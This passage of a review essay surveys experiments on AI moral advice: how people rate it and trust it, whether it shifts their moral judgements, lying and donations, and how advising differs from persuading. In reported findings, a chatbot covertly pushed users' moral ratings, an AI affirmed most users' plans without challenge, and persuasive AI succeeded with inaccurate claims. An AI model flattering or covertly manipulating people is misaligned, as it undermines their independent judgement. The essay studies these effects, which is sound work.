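Several studies have asked people to rate moral advice without telling them who wrote it. In one, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) compared answers from GPT-4 with answers from undergraduate philosophy students. People tended to find the AI's answers more virtuous and trustworthy, as Dolan (2024) reports in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*.

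A professional ethicist is a more demanding comparison than students. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared AI with ordinary people and then with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". In their first study, 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and they rated GPT-4o's above Appiah's on almost every measure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

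GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the Times published after GPT-4 came out. The researchers gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style wouldn't drive the ratings.

The first of their two studies, released in 2023 as the working paper *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, recruited 187 people. Those who rated single answers found the AI's advice about as useful as Appiah's. Those who saw both answers chose the AI's 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for people recruited online, 55.5% for a panel of academics and clergy, and 51.3% for business students at Wharton. Only the online group's preference was statistically distinguishable from an even split. Only 11 panel members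 made these choices, so such experts could still have a sizeable preference for either the AI's advice or Appiah's.

#### The effect of the label

The second study tested what happens when people know the source. Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups.

| What the group saw | What they chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
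| The dilemma and both answers, with the sources named | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with the sources hidden | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

Each group contained different people, so the study didn't observe anyone changing their mind, although Penn Today describes the result as resistant people becoming more accepting once they had seen how good the AI's advice was. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may be because the first group answered a different question. Someone can prefer a human adviser in general and still think the AI answered a particular question better.

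The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the 7-percentage-point gap between them is the effect of naming the source. This penalty is much smaller than the 26-point gap between the first and third groups.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI's advice less often after reading the answers. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether one may move beach gear left unattended. Appiah said clearly what to do, whereas the AI's answers were more abstract.

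Results from studies of advice in general differ on how much it matters that advice is labelled as AI-written. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated advice from ChatGPT as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew its source than when they thought another person had written it. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* found that the label lowered people's opinion of the author but not of the advice.

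#### Guessing who wrote it

People can often tell when an AI has written a moral judgement, but they make many mistakes. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, asked people to guess whether a human or an LLM had written a justification and to say whether they agreed with it. Participants guessed correctly more than half but less than 75% of the time. In the 2024 version of the study, *The Moral Turing Test*, 230 raters were right 64% of the time for one model and 71% for another. Accuracy fell below 60% when the researchers shortened one model's answers and added typing errors.

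These raters preferred the LLMs' justifications to the human ones in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge. But they were less likely to agree with a judgement when they believed it came from an AI, whether or not it did. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias.

This apparent bias against AI may partly have another cause. The researchers didn't control what raters believed about the source, so some raters may have disliked a judgement first and then decided that a machine must have written it. Myers and Everett found that people expect AIs to be utilitarian, which makes this more plausible. In Garcia and colleagues' data, words such as "lives" and "save", which often signal a utilitarian argument, were associated with disagreement. A rater who dislikes such arguments and associates them with AI would appear biased against AI, even if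 she judged every argument on its content. The Wharton study is better evidence of a bias, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the label.

#### How old the models are

All the models in these rating studies are old by the standards of late 2026. The 2024 version of the moral Turing test used two GPT-3.5 models from 2022, Aharoni and colleagues and the Wharton team used GPT-4, from 2023, and Dillion and colleagues used the newest, GPT-4o, from 2024. LLMs have improved a great deal since then, so people would probably rate the advice of current ones higher. It is harder to guess how the stated aversion has changed, because familiarity with chatbots may have reduced it, but people have also had more chances to see chatbots make mistakes. Myers and Everett didn't use a chatbot, only descriptions of an AI adviser, so their participants may have pictured something quite different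 from the chatbots they know.

### Why high ratings don't show that the advice is right

The ratings measure how useful or convincing people find the advice, and people can find bad advice convincing. Nobody has a list of correct answers to the questions in "The Ethicist" to check the advice against.

One reason is that people think well of advisers who agree with them. In Myers and Everett's first two studies, agreement with the advice predicted trust much more strongly than whether the adviser was human. An AI that tells most people what they already think will therefore get high ratings, even on questions where most people are wrong. According to Penn Today, Appiah attributed the Wharton result to the AI's persuasiveness and to the AI having found a "cultural average". The cultural average is often a sensible guide, but in a society that accepted slavery, a slaveholder's neighbours would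 have found it very reasonable for an adviser that followed the average to tell him he was doing nothing wrong.

Good writing also raises people's ratings of AI advice. Meincke and colleagues note that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models better at producing text that people rate highly. A high rating is therefore weaker evidence of moral insight.

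The raters also didn't have to live with the results of the advice. They imagined being the reader who had written to the newspaper, then moved on to the next dilemma. The woman who knows about the affair might think that telling her friend at once is excellent advice, but change her mind a month later if the friend has stopped speaking to her. Her later opinion wouldn't settle whether the advice was right either, but she would know how following it had turned out, which no rater did.

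The ratings are reasonable evidence that GPT-4 avoids errors most people would recognise. If it had regularly given advice that most people consider cruel or foolish, these studies would have shown that. But the ratings can't reveal errors that the raters share with the AI, which are the errors people most need a good adviser to help them avoid.

### Why people who distrust an AI may still follow it

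In their first two studies, Myers and Everett asked participants what they thought before showing them the advice, but not afterwards, so these studies can't show whether anyone's judgement changed. The researchers also say it is unclear whether people would use an AI adviser if they had a real choice.

Questions about preferences also tend to offer an unrealistic choice. The first Wharton group chose between a human expert and ChatGPT, as if both were available. The woman may prefer Appiah to a chatbot, but she can't call him, so she may have to choose between the chatbot and her own thoughts. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026), a study of religiosity and moral advice seeking, reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026. Presumably some of those users say they don't trust AI on moral questions.

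Two studies measured both trust and influence. Landes and colleagues gave people the same LLM-written advice on everyday dilemmas and attributed it to either an LLM or a human philosopher. People rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice persuaded them just as much when it was attributed to the LLM. A study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), also found that people trusted human advisers more. Participants still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties rather than to the greatest overall good.

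This can happen because a modest difference in trust should produce only a small difference in influence. If the woman thinks a human adviser's judgement is as precise as her own, the weight of advice should be 0.5. If she thinks the AI's is 20% less precise, the weight should be 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. She would move almost as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's, and an experiment could easily miss the difference.

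People may also follow an AI without giving it any credit. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who went along with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. We can't tell from these explanations whether a participant reached that conclusion alone or got it from the robot and came to regard it as their own.

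Distrust may have more effect on whether people ask an AI for moral advice at all. Most of these experiments give advice to every participant, including people who would never have asked a chatbot about a moral problem. If the most distrustful people avoid AI advice in ordinary life, their distrust protects them from its influence, an effect these experiments can't measure. The people who do ask would then be more trusting than the average participant, and perhaps easier to persuade.

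## Whether AI advice changes moral judgements

People change their moral judgements after advice from an AI. In the two experiments that counted how many participants changed their judgement after an adviser's recommendation, between a third and a half did. In two others, part of the change remained two weeks later. The earliest experiment found much less change, perhaps because its "AI" gave people information about themselves instead of a recommendation.

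### Experiments before ChatGPT

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in the United States which of two 40-year-old patients should get a donated kidney. One patient would live longer with the kidney, and the other had more children to support. In the two larger studies, with 322 and 369 people, participants first filled in a short questionnaire. Most then read a randomly assigned assessment of whether they cared more about life expectancy or dependents. Some believed that an AI had produced it, and in the last study others believed that "expert psychologists" had.

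| Assessment | Choices favouring the longer-lived patient, second study | The same, third study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

The psychologists' assessment in favour of life expectancy had a clear effect, larger than that of the same assessment from the AI. The evidence that the AI's assessment had any effect is weak. The 11-point rise in the second study just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), even though the researchers tested only for a shift in the expected direction. The 5-point rise in the third study was well short of the threshold (p = 0.15) and no bigger than the difference between the two groups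 that read no assessment. Assessments in favour of dependents had no detectable effect. Neither kind of assessment had a detectable effect in a smaller first study, where 91 people read the assessment after making ten choices.

The psychologists may have had more influence because they were called experts and the AI was not. Telling someone what she values is also different from telling her what to do. She can accept that she cares a lot about life expectancy and still give the kidney to a father of four.

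Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, tested recommendations on particular decisions. Their 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation. Some had one load of gas masks to deliver after an explosion at a chemical factory, and others had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone. In one rescue, participants could fly to a place with an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, or a 48% chance of saving 92. The second option saves the most people on average (44, compared with 28 for the first), but the first is much more likely to save anyone. Participants had 30 seconds to choose.

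Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and the two gave equally good advice. For some participants, the human and the AI only advised. For others, they made the decision unless the participant overruled them. This difference in role had no clear effect. People rated the AI as more capable than the human (5.66 against 5.15) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00). Many said that words such as "sincere" didn't fit an AI at all.

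Over four decisions in one study, people departed from the AI adviser's choice about as often as from the human adviser's, an average of 46% of the time against 47%. Tolmeijer and colleagues, who ran the study, conclude that people followed the AI more, but this is true only of the last two decisions, where people departed from the AI's choice 39% and 38% of the time and from the human's 46% and 43%. In the first two, they departed from the AI's choice slightly more often, though the difference could be chance. People may have come to rely on the AI more as they got used to it.

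The experiment can't show that either adviser changed anyone's judgement, because every participant received advice. Someone who flew to the recommended place might have chosen it without advice.

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) describes a follow-up with 351 people from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 302 from India. The Indian participants trusted the human expert more than the AI, whereas the OECD participants thought the AI was more capable. Here too, people in both samples followed the two advisers at similar rates, despite the difference in trust. The researchers recruited the samples through different websites, so that difference may not be entirely cultural.

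### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and recruited 1,851 US residents to read one each.

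Each participant then judged either the footbridge case or the switch case, in which someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. Most people find diverting the trolley easier to accept than pushing the stranger. Half of the answers were attributed to ChatGPT, and half to a "moral advisor" with no further description.

Among the participants analysed, the advice influenced judgements in both cases, whether or not it was attributed to ChatGPT. In the footbridge case, it reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no statistically significant difference, although in the footbridge case the advice seemed to have less influence when attributed to ChatGPT, and the difference was close to significant (p = 0.054).

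#### The people left out of the analysis

Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of the 1,851 participants (41%). After giving their judgement, participants had to say who had advised them and what the advice was, and the researchers excluded anyone who got either answer wrong. They had registered this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the results. One reason for the rule is that advice can hardly influence people who never read it.

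Random assignment makes groups alike only if everyone stays in them. People may more easily remember advice they agree with, and this alone could create an apparent effect.

Suppose the advice has no effect and half of the people in each group approve of the sacrifice, but 60% of those who agree with their advice pass the checks, compared with 30% of those who disagree with it. Of 100 people advised in favour, 30 who approve and 15 who disapprove would pass, so 67% of those who pass would approve. Of 100 people advised against, the numbers would be reversed, and 33% would approve. The analysis would show a gap of 33 percentage points even though nobody had changed their mind. In this example 45% of people pass, which is close to the real figure.

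Nobody knows whether participants' memories worked this way. Krügel and colleagues could have avoided the problem by testing people's understanding before they judged, or by also comparing everyone assigned to each group. I would therefore put limited weight on the size of the effect, though later experiments that excluded far fewer people make it quite believable that there was an effect.

#### Whether people notice the influence

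Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said yes. Only 67% thought the other participants would have done so, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

If the groups were alike to begin with, their judgements without advice should have been about the same. The researchers therefore worked out what each participant claimed she would have judged on her own, and compared the groups again. The claimed judgements still differed according to the advice, in both cases and under both labels. Some participants must therefore have been wrong about what they would have thought, though any one of them could have been right. Where ChatGPT was the named source, the gap was no smaller than the gap in actual judgements. People partly recognised the advice's influence only when it came from the human adviser in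 the footbridge case.

This result comes from the same 767 people, so it has the same weakness. In the invented example, where the advice has no effect, everyone who denies its influence is right, yet their claimed judgements still differ by 33 points. If the advice did have a substantial effect, as seems likely, many people failed to notice it. They may also fail to notice the influence of other people, so this may not be specific to AI.

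### Advice against a person's first judgement

Krügel and colleagues asked participants for only one judgement. Two later experiments recorded judgements both before and after the advice, which made it possible to count how many people changed theirs.

*Robots in the moral loop* reports a military field study in which 62 US cadets worked for three months on a command exercise with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets, chosen at random, and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered a hypothetical war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would result in about six million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians would result in about four million.

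After the cadets had chosen, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Of the cadets with the robot assistant, 20 of 41 (49%) changed their answer, compared with 10 of 21 (48%) with the human one. The groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Few cadets said they were obeying, and such statements never made up more than 8% of their explanations.

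The same assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had moved the first time, 28 moved again, and 16 of the 30 ended exactly where they had started. The researchers describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change. But only one of the 62 cadets finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the beginning, while about a third finished less willing, so the lasting effect came almost entirely from the second piece of advice.

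It is unclear why the cadets moved back. They may have found the case for protecting civilians stronger, or followed the advice they heard last. They also had good reason to return to their own opinions, because the adviser had contradicted itself. The study had no group that received the advice in the opposite order, which would have helped separate these explanations, and no group that reconsidered without advice.

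In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan, 74 of them aged 65 or older, to judge the switch and footbridge cases on a six-point scale. An experimenter then reminded participants of each answer and played a recording of ChatGPT producing arguments against it from five perspectives. After participants read these arguments aloud, 32% reversed their verdict in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. People who trusted AI more were no more likely to reverse.

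Some of these reversals were probably small. The scale has no midpoint, so moving one step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counts as a reversal. Some people would also have changed their answer on a second look, and others may have felt the experimenter expected them to. The study had no group that reconsidered alone and none that heard the same arguments from a person, so it can't show how much of the 32% or 37% was due to the arguments or to the fact that they came from an AI.

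### Chatbots with a moral outlook

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) let people talk at length with the AI adviser. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was designed to apply deontological principles, which treat some acts as wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and the other to apply utilitarian principles. A separate test confirmed that each chatbot followed its assigned principles.

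#### Measuring an outlook

The researchers wanted to know whether people's general outlook changed, as well as their verdicts. A person's verdict on a single dilemma is weak evidence of their outlook, because someone who would push the stranger off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or may just not mind harming the stranger.

They therefore used a method that Conway and Gawronski introduced in 2013, with two sets of ten dilemmas. In the first set, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two outlooks conflict. In the second, a similar act does too little good to justify it, so both outlooks reject it. Two scores follow from how often a person rejects the harm:

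utilitarian score = share rejected in second set − share rejected in first set

deontological score = share rejected in first set / (1 − utilitarian score)

If a woman rejects nine of the ten harms that do little good and six of the ten that do a lot, her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, because the benefits change her answer in three cases out of ten. Her deontological score is 0.6 / 0.7, or 0.86, because she refuses to do harm in six of the seven cases where the benefits don't change her answer.

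#### How far people moved

In the first study, 124 people judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with one of the two chatbots, typically for two or three exchanges, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The table shows the researchers' scores, scaled so that 0 is the average across the whole study and 1 is roughly one standard deviation above it.

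| Chatbot | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened people's support for the matching moral outlook, deontological or utilitarian, without significantly weakening their support for the other. These changes were large for a single session. Right afterwards, the average person who had talked with the deontological chatbot had a higher deontological score than about 82% of those who had talked with the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the figure was about 70%. The average person in the utilitarian chatbot's group had a higher utilitarian score than 84% of the other group right after the session and 77% two weeks later.

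The first study had no group without a chatbot, but the second did. Among its 274 US participants, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with people who judged alone, and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. Both chatbots therefore influenced people's judgements. This time the deontological chatbot also lowered utilitarian scores, by 0.75 standard deviations.

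#### Whether the change reached political views

Participants in the second study also rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed, such as mandatory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, which in turn made them less likely to say they would vote for each of the 11 policies. The largest reduction was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for a policy guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect.

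These estimates are less secure than the others because they combine the chatbot's effect on people's scores with the association between scores and policy views, and random assignment supports only the first. Religious people, for example, may be more likely both to reject harm in dilemmas and to oppose abortion. If so, raising someone's score by talking about dilemmas might not change their view of abortion.

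### How long the changes last

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also followed people for two weeks, but asked about more ordinary wrongs. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a man loudly tells his wife that her dinner tastes awful. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change their rating without telling them. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

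When people had rated an act as quite immoral, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. When they had rated an act as fairly innocent, the chatbot argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later, although only 26 people contributed to this comparison. Ratings hardly changed after the harmless conversations. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the offender deserved.

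The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, because some of them are extreme by accident. The harmless conversations don't fully control for this, since they followed both high and low ratings, and the downward drift of the high ones would cancel out the upward drift of the low ones. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The evidence would be more convincing if the chatbot had also tried to push some high ratings higher.

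Teng and colleagues also say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings wasn't statistically significant. They infer that people were unaware of the influence because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had changed their minds would have given stronger evidence.

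In earlier research cited for comparison, people's conformity to the opinions of others faded within about three days. Neither of the two-week experiments included a human adviser, so they don't establish that an AI's influence lasts longer than a person's.

Participants in the two experiments gave their final answers without the chatbot, so it is unlikely that they were only being polite to it. But both experiments retested people on cases they had already discussed. Someone who remembers concluding that the manager did nothing terrible may repeat that answer without having changed her view of favouritism. Using new cases at the follow-up would show whether people had learned a principle or were just remembering their earlier answers.

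A judgement can also last for two weeks and still be easy to reverse. Lyu and Teng gave their participants no contrary advice during that time, whereas the cadets received some within the same session, and most of them moved back. In ordinary life, the effect probably depends on whom people talk to next. The chatbot's influence on the woman who knows about the affair may disappear if she discusses it with her sister the following day, or grow if she keeps returning to the same chatbot. None of these experiments tested repeated moral advice over months.

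### What hypothetical dilemmas can show

Invented cases let researchers give everyone the same facts and vary only the advice, so they can tell whether the advice changed people's judgements. Lyu and colleagues also cite research linking answers to dilemmas with some real decisions.

People can change their answer to a dilemma without changing their moral views. Dilemmas ask people to accept that an act will have exactly the stated result, but many don't. A man may refuse to push a stranger in front of a trolley because he doubts that a body would stop it. If a chatbot convinces him that it would, he may change his answer while keeping the same moral principles.

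The choice of cases probably makes people look easier to influence than they generally are. Trolley cases are famous because people feel torn about them. Teng and colleagues picked acts because people in a pilot study had rated them near the middle of the scale, with average confidence of only 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could talk someone out of a firm conviction, such as that it is wrong to beat a child.

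The measured effects could be too small for other reasons. The chatbots were much less capable than those of late 2026, and people who seek advice may be easier to persuade than participants who never asked for it.

Participants judging hypothetical cases don't face the consequences of their answers. Some who change their verdict would presumably hesitate to act on the new one, so experiments with real money are a useful check.

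## Whether AI advice changes what people do

People lied more for money after an AI advised them to, and they gave more to charity after talking with an AI that researchers had told to raise donations. But an AI that simply advised people on how much to donate had no detectable effect on what they gave. In a larger study, three-quarters of participants said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice, but the researchers did not observe whether they had.

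### Advice to lie for money

In Leib and colleagues' die-rolling experiment, the payoff was 50 pence for each point a participant reported, up to £3 for a 6. A random tenth of the 1,817 participants received this money.

The researchers asked 367 other people to write the advice. Some could earn a £3 bonus if a reader reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a 6. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, on these texts to write similar ones. They screened out unclear texts and kept 40 each from the people and GPT-J, 20 encouraging honesty and 20 encouraging a report of 6.

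People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average. Honest reports would average 3.5, so some people lied even without advice. The table shows the averages for people who read advice without knowing who wrote it.

| Advice | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Lie | 4.59 | 4.58 |

The AI's advice to lie raised the average overstatement from 0.48 to 1.09 points. The share of people who reported a 6 rose from 21% to 32%, compared with the 17% expected from honest reports.

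Knowing the source of the advice made no difference. People who knew that an AI had written the advice to lie reported an average of 4.61, almost the same as those who didn't know. When asked to guess the source, the second group was right half the time, no better than chance.

Advice to be honest didn't detectably reduce lying, although there was plenty to prevent. The result for the AI's advice is uncertain enough that the advice could have prevented about half of the lying. But the average report stayed between about 3.9 and 4.1 when either source advised honesty, with or without disclosure.

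Advice to lie may work because it gives people an excuse to do something that pays. Participants who read it rated lying as more justifiable than did those who read advice to be honest (41 versus 28 out of 100). However, they gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so they may have been defending what they had just done. DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom (2026) registered three studies under the title *Decision making following advice from humans and AI*, one of which addresses this question more directly by asking people, with or without advice, how socially appropriate different ways of splitting $10 are.

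In a 2025 study by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, evaluators punished selfish people less if an adviser, AI or human, had encouraged selfishness, and more if the adviser had encouraged generosity. Evaluators held people who followed selfish advice from an AI more responsible than people who followed it from a human, but didn't punish them more.

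### Advice about giving to charity

Leib and colleagues' participants read a short text and couldn't reply. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants could discuss a decision with their adviser. Of the 572 people in the final sample, 423 decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The rest acted as advisers. The researchers promised to carry out the decision of anyone who won.

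Researchers randomly assigned people to chat with ChatGPT-5.5, chat with another participant, or decide without advice. They truthfully told people which kind of adviser they had.

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant, even though people rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the human advisers, and found its advice more convincing. The AI also wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers.

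These ratings contradict the usual preference for human advisers, probably because the advisers were ordinary participants rather than experts. About a third of the people with a human adviser also doubted that they were talking to a human. Leaving out these doubters didn't change the result for donations.

#### What the Bayes factors allow one to conclude

A non-significant difference could mean that advice has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Maier and colleagues used Bayes factors to help distinguish these possibilities. Here, a Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if two groups don't differ than if they do.

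The Bayes factor in favour of no difference was 5.92 for human advice against no advice, 5.21 for AI advice against human advice, and 2.37 for AI advice against no advice. Someone who began by thinking "no difference" and "some difference" equally likely should end up 86%, 84% and 70% confident of no difference, respectively. The last comparison matters most for whether AI advice changes behaviour, and it provides only weak evidence of no difference.

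The Bayes factor also depends on how large a difference one expects if there is one. Maier and colleagues used a standard setting that gives even odds of a difference larger than 0.7 standard deviations, about £17 in this experiment. The data are strong evidence against a difference that large, which makes "no difference" look good by comparison, but they are much weaker evidence against a difference of £3 or £4.

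People with AI advice gave £4.60 less than people with none, and the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. So the AI probably didn't make people much more generous, but it could have reduced donations by as much as a third. The paper's full title says neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

#### What the AI recommended

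When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an amount to 64% of people, and these suggestions averaged £36.70. Human advisers' suggestions averaged £35.90.

Maier and colleagues think the AI adapted to each user's point of view. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged a plan outright. The instructions for both the AI and the human advisers also included an example of someone giving £47, which may have brought their suggestions closer together. Whatever the cause, asking the model a single direct question would have given a very misleading picture of the advice people received.

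Most people seem to have stayed fairly close to what they planned to give before the conversation, since those plans account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. The AI could still have persuaded some people to give more and others to give less, and those changes could offset each other in the averages. The group without advice never stated a plan, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

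### Advice in economic games

Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that advice from both humans and AI made people more cooperative and generous, but human advice did so more. Their participants played three games for tokens worth one US cent each:

- In the stag hunt, two players get 100 tokens each if both cooperate. A player who cooperates alone gets nothing, and a player who doesn't cooperate gets a safe 50.
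- In the public goods game, two players pay into a fund that grows by half, then share it equally.
- In the dictator game, one player decides how much of 100 tokens to give the other.

Babin and Chauhan report that human advice raised the chance of cooperating in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to the fund by 19%, and giving in the dictator game by 8%. The dictator game is the closest of the three to a moral choice. In the stag hunt, even a selfish player earns the most by cooperating if they expect the other player to cooperate.

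The human advice may have worked better because of its content. The supplement to an earlier version, *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), prints the AI's advice, which is heavily hedged. In the stag hunt, the AI tells players to consider how much risk they can tolerate and adds that no strategy is definitively correct. In the dictator game, it suggests considering fairness, self-interest and altruism. The human advice was more specific and appealed more to social norms. When Leib and colleagues compared human and AI texts with the same aim and similar quality, the source made no difference.

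In some versions of the experiment, players chose their own adviser. If more cooperative people prefer human advice, players who chose a human adviser would have cooperated more whatever the advice said.

### Saying that one followed advice

The largest study of personal advice relied on what people said they did afterwards. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. The team works mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

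Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said so. But 60% of the people who had talked about hobbies also said they had followed its advice.

The figure for hobbies shows that a high rate of reported following doesn't necessarily mean the advice changed what people did, since they may follow advice to do what they would have done anyway. The 16-percentage-point gap doesn't measure the effect of personal advice either, because both groups received advice, and suggestions about hobbies may be easier or harder to follow than personal advice.

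Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think looks best. People can also understate how much advice influenced them. Most of Krügel and colleagues' participants denied that advice had influenced their verdicts on the trolley cases, although it probably had.

Observing what people do avoids these errors, but doesn't show what they would have done without the advice. To learn that, researchers also need random assignment. They could pick problems with two reasonable solutions, have the chatbot recommend one at random, and check later which one people chose. This would be hard to do ethically with a question like whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair.

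#### Whether people felt better

People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation than people who had discussed hobbies, but there was no difference two to three weeks later. There was also no sign that discussing a problem made more people seriously anxious or depressed.

People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but this was just as true of those who had followed advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

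Well-being is also an imperfect test of moral advice, since doing the right thing can make someone miserable.

### Advising and persuading

An AI told to raise money can have a large effect on how much people give. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser, or with an AI about something unrelated. They didn't know whether they were talking to a human. The researchers told Claude to persuade people by describing what their donation would achieve. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

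Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, they couldn't detect an effect of either conversation on donations.

In Maier and colleagues' experiment, an effect of the same size relative to the prize would have been about £21. The experiment was large enough to detect that easily, so the difference between the two results is probably not due to chance.

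The AI in Maier and colleagues' experiment was meant to advise people, whereas Claude was meant to persuade them. An adviser answers a person's question and tries to help her decide well, without a fixed outcome in mind, while a persuader looks for the best way to reach an outcome chosen in advance. If someone mentions that she is behind on her rent, an adviser might suggest keeping the money, while a fundraiser might ask for a smaller gift. The fundraiser succeeds if she donates, but the adviser may succeed even if she rejects the advice, provided she has thought about her decision more carefully.

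Persuasion can change people's opinions without improving their judgement. In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. People were also very poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

The two donation experiments also used different charities, models and amounts of money, and people may part with a £1 bonus more easily than with £97. Only Maier and colleagues told people that they were talking to an AI, although Leib and colleagues' results suggest that this matters little. A better test would use one model and one donation decision, and randomly tell the model either to advise people or to raise money.

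#### Persuasion that looks like advice

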